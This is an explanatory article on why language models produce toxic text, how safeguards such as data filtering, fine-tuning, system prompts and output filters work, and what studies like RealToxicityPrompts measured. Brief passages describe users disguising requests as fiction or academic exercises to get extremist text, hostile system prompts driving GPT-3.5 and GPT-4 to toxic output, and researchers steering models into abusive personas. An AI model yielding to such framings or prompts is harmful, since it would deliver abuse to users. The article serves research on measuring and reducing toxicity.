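# Toxic output from large language models: why safeguards miss it and what release pressure adds

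## What is toxic output, and which safeguards stand between a model and its users?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, many of them from the web, where abuse, hatred and threats appear alongside ordinary writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further and built into products. Most of what they write is harmless, but some is not, so developers have put safeguards at several points to keep harmful text from reaching people.

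Toxic output is model text that is hateful, harassing, threatening or sexually abusive, or that encourages self-harm. For example, a hateful reply might describe people from a certain country as thieves by nature. A harassing one might read "everyone in your class laughs at you, and they are right", and a threatening one "I know which bus you take home". A chatbot that keeps making sexual remarks to someone who has asked it to stop is producing sexually abusive text. A reply can encourage self-harm just by agreeing with a desperate user that hurting oneself brings relief.

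Other definitions are wider. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the comment-scoring tool Perspective API, which researchers have used heavily, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, defines "toxic" in almost the same words and lists insults, profanity, sexual content and derogatory remarks about identity as separate categories. *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of 372 studies by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), separates explicit toxicity, such as slurs and swearwords, from implicit toxicity, which is expressed through sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor. For example, the sarcastic remark "How brave of her to apply" contains no word that a list of slurs would catch. A reply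 with swearwords in a cheerful remark about the weather is profane but not toxic in the sense that matters here.

Developers also test for two failures that are easy to confuse with toxicity. One is dangerous technical knowledge, such as working instructions for a bomb, which can come in perfectly courteous prose; the harm lies in what a reader could do with it. The other is factual error: a wrong date in a history essay misleads the reader and insults nobody. The distinction has practical consequences. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written standard for how its models should behave, OpenAI allows hateful text to appear in a critical or educational setting but allows no such exception for a precise methamphetamine recipe, whatever purpose the user gives. (OpenAI has since revised the standard. The August 2026 changes that it lists in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern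 teenagers, false premises and what a model tells users about its own limits.)

### Borderline cases

The same words can be toxic in one reply and harmless in the next, and this is where people start to disagree.

Linguists distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "he called my sister vermin and nobody objected" is only mentioning the insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to people who quote hate speech to answer it, because a classifier may mistake their answers for hate. OpenAI gives an example of two model replies that reproduce the same line of 1930s antisemitic propaganda. It accepts the reply that marks the line as propaganda and explains why such language dehumanises people, and rejects the one that presents it as a common slogan of the time. Similarly, if a user pastes in an abusive letter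 and asks for a translation, OpenAI wants the model to provide it because the user already has the content.

Fiction is harder to judge, because a villain in a novel has to talk like one, but users can also present a request as a story to get output the model would otherwise refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 complied slightly more often than its predecessor when testers asked for an extremist's voice and called it an academic or historical exercise, according to Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and safeguards).

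Members of a group also use reclaimed slurs among themselves without hostility. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes a test set built from tweets by gender-queer authors. The researchers replaced the slur in each tweet with other slurs and had gender-queer people judge the results. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, reports that two automatic classifiers both gave their highest toxicity ratings to examples with reclaimed slurs, and that drag slang like "throw shade" could rate just as high. One of these classifiers is part of the pipeline that filters Dolma, a public collection of training text, so errors of this kind can affect a model before training begins.

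Medical questions pose the opposite problem, since refusing to answer can be the mistake. OpenAI expects a plain biological answer to a crude question about sex. Advice on reducing harm is less settled. In one case recorded by Anthropic's testers, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and marked many such replies as failures, even though they discouraged drug use and a nurse might well have graded them differently.

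*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measures how much people disagree about what is toxic, using about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, among them Muslims, women and Black people. Each post got six ratings, half from members of the group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, although for posts about Asians they tended to miss harm that members recognised. Context also changed the ratings. When the researchers added a comment before and after a post, some posts about Muslims, women and Black people went from harmless to toxic, while for the other groups the ratings mostly shifted towards harmless. The posts came from a collection of machine-written remarks about minorities, and raters found about 40% of them toxic, so disagreement over ordinary chatbot replies is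 probably much smaller. Some disagreement remains, though, and any statistic about toxic output depends on what its compilers counted as toxic.

### One reply, from training data to correction

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the family upstairs, recent immigrants, keeps the whole building awake, and asks for a nasty note to push under their door. The reply could be a firm complaint, a rude one, or an attack on where the family comes from. Decisions the developer made long before partly determine which reply the user gets.

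The choice of pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, determines what the model can pick up in the first place. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, puts that model's pretraining data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. A collection of that size will contain many quarrels between neighbours, some of them ugly.

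The next safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes or rewrites unwanted documents before training. For illegal material, OpenAI mentions keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. It also mentions filtering for safety in general, but doesn't say how much text this removes. Filtering changes how often hateful notes appear in the training data, but it can hardly remove every trace of the attitude behind them, because histories and news reports describe it too.

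In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. This produces a base model, which has not been trained in how to behave. Given the opening lines of a vicious note, a base model is likely to keep writing in the same tone, since such notes usually continue that way.

Safety fine-tuning is later training, guided by the developer's written rules, that teaches the model to refuse or to answer harmlessly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can switch off, from defaults, which a user can. OpenAI's ban on hateful content about protected groups is a hard rule. Its rule against abuse in general is a default, so a short, balding professor who asks for jokes about himself should get them. Similarly, the user with the noisy neighbours may get a rude note about the noise,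 but nothing about the family's origins. OpenAI concedes that its models do not always comply, partly because no training can cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and a company can rewrite it in an afternoon. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Adding the system prompt of the company's own chatbot reduced the share of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. These are not rates of toxic output, because the tests also covered subjects such as illegal drugs, but they show how much protection a few pages of instructions can add.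 An outside company that builds on the bare model and writes no such instructions lacks that protection.

An output filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's text before or while the user sees it. If the note about the neighbours contains a slur, the filter can withhold the reply, whatever caused the model to write it. OpenAI combines trained refusals with output filters and later, offline checks for misuse. Published tests often leave the filter out. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI explains that it ran its benchmarks of harmful requests without these outer safeguards, so the results measure the model's own behaviour and are weak evidence of what reached users.

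Users can report toxic output that the filter misses. They can also report legitimate requests that were wrongly blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic asking users to click thumbs-down or file an appeal when its safeguards do this. But reports come only after the output has reached the user, and they depend on someone objecting to it, which a user who asked for a hateful note and received one has little reason to do.

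Correction, the last step, tends to begin with whatever is quickest to change. When Claude Mythos 5 gave worse replies in test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic addressed most of the problem by changing its chatbot's system prompt and left a deeper fix to the training of future models. It changed the prompt again before launching Claude Fable 5.1 because some replies had treated self-harm as an effective way to cope, but the change only partly helped.

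### How toxicity is scored

Filtering data, testing a model and running an output filter all require a way to decide which texts are toxic, and three methods are in common use.

Researchers usually use human ratings as the reference for judging toxicity. A rating form in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) lists signs to look for, such as insults, threats, obscenity and negativity about someone's identity, and offers five levels from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Researchers then combine several people's answers, often by majority vote. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, and a majority vote hides the kind of disagreement that Suvarna and colleagues found.

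A classifier is a program trained on such ratings. It gives a text a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. A sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Because the score doesn't measure severity, a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a cruel remark that half the readers miss. Somebody still has to choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

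Many researchers are turning to language models to grade text on a written scale. The direction of each scale needs checking because studies number them differently. The scale in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) runs from 1 for hate speech and threats to 5 for polite text, while Suvarna and colleagues had their human raters use 5 for the worst.

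Such graders have their own biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the model Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic and Haiku 22%. Haiku's ratings depended heavily on the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article, but not after the researchers changed "you" to "they". They did not find this bias when Haiku graded chatbot dialogues, which is reassuring for anyone measuring model output. Still, a threefold gap on the same comments is a good reason not to compare toxicity rates from different graders.

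### Three factors

Three rates are enough to describe the whole chain in numbers. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are toxic before filtering. The miss rate is the share of toxic texts that a filter lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter blocks. The amount of toxic text that reaches users then follows from an identity:

toxic outputs delivered = number of outputs × base rate × miss rate

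A hypothetical service produces 10 million replies a day, of which one in 10,000 is toxic. If its filter misses 20% of those 1,000 toxic replies, 200 reach users. Halving the number of replies, the toxic share or the miss rate would halve that figure. The false positive rate is not part of this calculation, but it limits how strict a filter can be. At a rate of 1%, the filter would also block about 100,000 harmless replies a day.

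The identity is exact only if the miss rate is measured on the model's own toxic replies. A filter that catches forum insults well may do worse on a chatbot's polite contempt. Training data, filtering, fine-tuning and the system prompt all affect the base rate, and the output filter determines the miss rate. User reports and corrections can lower both, but only for future replies.

Release pressure, the incentive to ship a model or an update sooner because rivals may ship first, could affect any of the three factors. A company in a hurry might skip staged release, in which a small share of users gets a new model first and access widens step by step, so more outputs would go out before serious flaws were known. It might cut safety fine-tuning short and accept a higher base rate, or launch with a filter tuned to an older model's mistakes. But it might just as easily keep its safeguards intact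 and save time elsewhere, and the number of outputs grows with a product's popularity whether or not anyone rushed. Whether release pressure increases the toxic output that people receive is an open question that only evidence from tests, incidents and release records can answer.

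## Why does training on web text produce toxic output?

In pretraining, a model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is

loss = −log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

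The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct next token a high probability, and large when it gives that token a low probability. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is kind or cruel. A page of insults counts as much as a page of recipes of the same length, and training can reduce the loss on the insults only by making the model better at predicting them.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. A model generates text by drawing tokens from the probabilities it learned for prediction, so one that predicts hostile threads well can also write them.

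Take the unfinished sentence "The family upstairs is", and suppose that only three words ever follow it in some invented training text. Sometimes the sentence comes after a polite opening ("We moved in last week and everyone has been so kind"), and sometimes after a hostile one ("This building went downhill when they let those people in"). The words follow with these frequencies:

| Opening | "lovely" | "noisy" | "vermin" |
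|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Hostile | 5% | 55% | 40% |

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies. After the hostile opening, this minimum is 0.85 (using natural logarithms). A model that used the polite probabilities there too would have a loss of 2.54, mostly because "vermin" appears often and the model would give it a probability of only 1%. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing "vermin" four times in ten after the hostile opening.

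It also leaves a 1% chance of "vermin" after the polite opening, because a few passages in the data started out friendly and turned nasty. Over 25 attempts, the chance of at least one "vermin" is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

If this account is right, better predictors should match the tone of a prompt more closely. DeepMind found this in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), its report on the Gopher models. As prompts became more toxic, larger models responded with more toxic text than smaller ones did, although the effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low, did not increase with model size and stayed slightly below that of the training data. When DeepMind put a description of a respectful, polite assistant before the conversation, toxicity largely stopped increasing with model size. A base model continues from an instruction to be polite as it does from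 any other text, and larger models may make better use of it.

### RealToxicityPrompts

The usual test of this behaviour is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers drew sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of about 8 million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences for toxicity with Perspective API, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts were themselves toxic, a far larger share than on the web, because the researchers wanted enough toxic examples to study.

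The researchers tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and a model called CTRL, which they ran in two settings, one for web text and one for Wikipedia. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The researchers also counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

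After toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity score was between 0.71 and 0.78, and 82% to 90% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. After non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum was still between 0.49 and 0.58, and 44% to 60% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With no prompt, every model produced text scoring above 0.5 within 100 attempts, and most produced text scoring above 0.9 within 1,000.

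Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they make a typical reply look more toxic than it is. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic prompts, but a 2.6% chance per continuation would produce that figure if every prompt carried the same risk. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same small GPT-2 and found that 4.2% were toxic.

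The two results are not strictly comparable because Jigsaw kept changing Perspective. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the 2020 prompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Gehman and colleagues also read a score of 0.5 as a 50% probability of toxicity, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Among mostly harmless texts, a score of 0.5 would then mean a lower probability, and counts based on it would be too high. However, when Gehman and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 80% of them.

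RealToxicityPrompts also examined training data for the source of the toxicity. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of documents were toxic. In the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2, the share was 4.3%, or roughly 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 documents in the collection had also appeared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

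Books can also be a source of toxic output. GPT-1 was trained on books, and without a prompt it reached high toxicity scores in fewer attempts than the other models, which fits the high toxicity of its book collection. A respectable style also doesn't protect a model when the prompt leads it away from that style. Without a prompt, CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models, but after non-toxic prompts it still wrote something toxic 44% of the time, compared with 50% in its web setting.

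The researchers then tried to detoxify GPT-2. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of 25 texts was toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| With a list of banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

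Banning swearwords and slurs did little to reduce toxic output, presumably because a model can be abusive in ordinary words. Further training on non-toxic text worked much better, but GPT-2 had already learned from the toxic documents, so this doesn't test the effect of removing them beforehand. PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal state while it writes, lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts to 17%, but it had only ten attempts per prompt and therefore fewer chances to fail.

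For 327 prompts, every model, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one text that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or words such as "full of", which often come before something rude on the web.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The 2020 models were all base models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on seven newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, came as both base models and instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had trained further on requests and suitable answers.

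After toxic prompts, the toxicity rate was 98.8% for the Llama base model and 99.5% for the Mistral base model. Instruction tuning lowered these rates to 62.8% and 79.3%. After non-toxic prompts, Llama's rate fell from 20.3% to 2.6% and Mistral's from 21.7% to 4.7%. In relative terms, tuning cut the toxicity rate by about four fifths or more after non-toxic prompts, but by only 36% (Llama) and 20% (Mistral) after toxic ones, where the pull towards imitation was strongest.

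Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores. That cannot be right, because they also give the Llama base model an expected maximum of 0.84, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. The percentages are more likely the shares of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in the 2020 study. The comparison between base and tuned models still holds, but 62.8% cannot be taken as the chance that a single reply is toxic. The models also had to complete broken-off sentences, many of them obscene, and few people use a chatbot that way.

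The researchers read a sample of the most toxic outputs and found that the kind of toxicity usually carried over from the prompt. Insults led to insults, and sexual language led to more sexual language. In one case, a model completed the user's insult and in the next sentence declined to engage with that kind of language. The model's tendency to continue text seems to have produced the first part of that reply, and its later training to be polite the second.

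### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist content. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote like the board's users, often reproducing their deliberate racism, sexism and homophobia.

In June 2022 Kilcher had the model post on /pol/ through a bot without disclosing that it was a machine, and most of the users who argued with it did not realise. Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which first restricted and then disabled access to it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the deployment.

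The episode is limited as evidence about causes because the bot was always replying to hostile threads on /pol/, so its posts don't show how much of their toxicity came from the new training and how much from the thread. The last row of the table above is better evidence because some of those texts were written without a prompt. In that row, further training on toxic documents raised GPT-2's rate from 33% to 93%. However, both cases involve training data with a high concentration of toxic text, and neither shows how much difference a few percent of toxic documents makes in an ordinary pretraining collection.

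### Imitation, associations and instructions

A language model can produce toxic output because it imitates the context, because it has learned to associate groups with insults, or because a user or the operator who writes the system prompt explicitly instructs it to. Web data explains some of these causes better than others.

Training on web text explains imitation best. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the open model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its pretraining. They compared the model's internal activity when it wrote as an evil or impolite character and when it wrote as the opposite. They recorded the difference as a direction in that activity, and found usable directions after about 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model still made its replies more evil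 or more impolite, so later training had not erased what the directions represent.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they split the model's internal activity into separate features, using a tool trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature responded most strongly to documents in which morally dubious characters speak abusively. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain. Such experiments show that a model can still produce a hostile voice, but they don't measure how often it does so without this intervention.

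Models can imitate toxic text even when no one asks for abuse. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models 1,200 toxic prompts from the 2020 collection. The average toxicity score was 17.7% with a neutral system prompt and 13.5% with one that prohibited toxic content, so the prohibition reduced the score by only about a quarter.

Models also learn associations with groups from their training data, though these are harder to measure. DeepMind had Gopher complete sentences such as "The Muslim person could", changing only the group, and found clearly more negative continuations for some groups than for others. It concluded that its models had inherited features of past and present discourse about those groups. Zhang and colleagues estimated which words in a prompt contributed most to very toxic outputs. Nouns contributed most, and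 they often included words for minorities. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not compare the result with harmless outputs and nouns are common in any text. The toxicity scorer may also have exaggerated the link. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Explicit instructions are different because developers train models to follow them after pretraining. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about equally toxic when told nothing, and much more toxic when told to be toxic. *DecodingTrust* (2023) found the same weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced toxic text in up to 100% of cases under some hostile system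 prompts, even when the text to be continued was harmless.

Much of the little toxicity in ordinary use also appears because users request it. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) examined 52,002 pairs of everyday instructions and replies, and only 13 scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The most toxic replies answered requests for things like an alliterative insult or an aggressive conversation between two people. The model learned the vocabulary for those replies from web text, but it used that vocabulary on request because it had been trained to follow instructions.

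## Can toxic text be removed before training?

Developers can remove toxic text from training data in several ways. Most of these make the base model less toxic, but no experiment so far has eliminated toxic output. Filtering also has side effects, and some researchers argue that a model trained on toxic text is easier to make polite later.

### Blocklists and classifiers

The easiest method is a blocklist, a list of banned words, because it requires only a text search. C4, a widely used collection of web text, excludes every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities.

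A classifier scores the whole document, so it can catch abuse that contains no banned word and keep harmless pages that contain one. It needs more computing than a text search, but the amount is manageable if a blocklist screens the documents first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used such a two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to remove text about biological threats. A keyword list let about 92% of the documents through, and only the rest went to a classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

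In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of filter with their own method. They trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and replaced whatever a filter removed with clean text, so every model saw the same amount. Then they had each model write 25 continuations per prompt, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, for a model with 1 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

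| Training method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts, implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 84.8% | 33.5% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Blocklist | 63.7% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Classifier | 51.3% | 20.1% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 10.1% | 2.9% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

Filtering with the classifier worked better than filtering with the blocklist, and neither made the model worse at predicting text. But even after classifier filtering, the model still produced something toxic within 25 attempts for half of the toxic prompts and a fifth of the harmless ones. The test also favoured the classifier, because the researchers used it both to clean the data and to score the results. When they scored the same continuations with a program trained to recognise implicit toxicity, classifier filtering reduced the rate of toxic output by only 27%, compared with 40%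 on the original measure.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Deleting a document also deletes whatever facts it contains. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with added context. One page was a bare catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The model turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of such text. Producing it takes far more compute than running a classifier because a model has to write every word.

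Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to stay closer to the original wording. They gave a model hateful sentences with an instruction to rewrite them harmlessly, and ran a smaller model, trained on hate speech, alongside it. Wherever the hateful model gave a token a much higher probability than the rewriting model did, the program made that token less likely, and it intervened more strongly the more the two models disagreed. It then generated several versions of each sentence and kept the one with the highest score:

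score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity in meaning to the original

The researchers then trained four existing models further on the rewritten sentences. For GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. For remarks about disabled people, a group they had left out of the rewriting, the chance fell from 40% to 19%. Most of the drop from 54% to 18% came from using the hateful model, since the rewriting instruction alone lowered the rate only to 48%.

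However, this was further training of a finished model, like the 2020 attempts to detoxify GPT-2, so it doesn't test rewriting the pretraining data. The treated model's text also became repetitive, with about half as many different word pairs relative to its length.

### Penalising toxic tokens

Coalson and colleagues' own method, IF-Guide, leaves the toxic text in the data and changes what the model learns from it. To find the tokens responsible for toxic output, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. Each training token gets a score:

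score = −(g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(token)

Here ∇loss(token) describes how the token's loss changes with the model's parameters. The two g terms are the parameter changes that would most quickly raise the probability of a set of toxic continuations and a set of harmless ones, respectively. H describes the curvature of the loss, which the researchers could only approximate. A high score means that learning this token makes toxic continuations more likely. Without subtracting g_harmless, commas and words like "the" would also score highly, because they help a model write any text.

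The researchers selected tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with documents in which such tokens cluster, and added the token on either side. They stopped at 2% of all the training data. For the selected tokens they reversed the sign of the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(ordinary token) + Σ log P(selected token)

A model trained with this formula gets a penalty for predicting an insult correctly.

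This worked far better than either filter, as the last row of the table above shows, but it also lowered quality more. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, and accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers applied the same penalty to finished models in a round of further training, almost no quality was lost, and toxicity still fell by a factor of three or more.

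Deleting influential text was much less effective than penalising it. In a preliminary test with a simpler version of the score, the researchers removed the most influential 10% of documents, and toxicity fell by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced toxicity by a third but made perplexity 21% worse.

Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or 7.5 hours with shortcuts and a smaller scoring model. At the faster rate, the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra would take about 75,000 processor-hours. A large developer could afford that, but it's unclear whether the method works at that scale, since the largest models the researchers trained from scratch had about 1 billion parameters.

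The treated model could also still produce toxic text. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity that suppressed toxic output, and when they pushed the activity the opposite way, every test prompt produced it.

### Side effects of filtering

In the standard study of the drawbacks of filtering, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. For toxicity, they removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. The strictest filters produced the least toxic models, but those models were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after extra training on that task. This is a drawback because developers use language models to grade and filter toxic output. The best detectors came from a reverse filter that removed the *least*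 toxic documents.

Filtering also weakened question answering on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.9 left 95% of the data and lowered average performance by 0.7%. A threshold of 0.3 left 61% and lowered it by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the drop. That is probably not the whole explanation, since removing low-quality text left only 46% of the data but raised performance by 0.7%.

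A likelier reason is that toxic documents are often well written. In these collections, they scored higher for quality than non-toxic ones, and books were among both the best-written and the most toxic sources. Removing all books lowered question-answering performance by 2.7% but barely reduced toxicity after non-toxic prompts (from 45.4 to 43.5 out of 100). The quality filter made models more toxic, so a developer who combines it with a toxicity filter may lose some of the reduction in toxicity.

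Filters also remove harmless text by and about minorities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (output filters that can also check prompts) on sentences from Common Crawl. It compares only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The word list behind C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The guardrails, built by organisations on three continents, were biased in the same direction. One list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, because it contains few words about transgender people.

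The most extreme result was for Central Americans. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about them, while the classifier used for the Dolma collection flagged 8.1%. The C4 list consists mostly of sexual vocabulary, so many of these sentences may have been sexual. The audit doesn't control for the topic of the sentences, so it can't show how much of the gap between groups comes from the mention of a group alone.

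Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The Dolma classifier flagged one sentence that only described how to examine a wart. These figures exaggerate the error rate on ordinary web text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, a filter that deletes so many sentences people would keep removes more than abuse, and a model trained on what remains will have read less about the people concerned.

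### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that filtering can make a model harder to correct later. Their reasoning is that a model needs more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions in its internal activity that represent them overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

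entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (the same or exactly opposite directions). If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity will damage its informal speech too. In a toy model that fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled when the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way.

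To test this, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. Models with more 4chan text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal activity separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's attention heads (small units that work in parallel) became very good at it.

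This matters for steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. Li and colleagues steered the 30 most suitable heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), DPO (training a model to prefer the better of two answers) and a prompt that asked for respectful text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and ToxiGen is a set of machine-written remarks about 13 minority groups. The last columns give the average loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse language.

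| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
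| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

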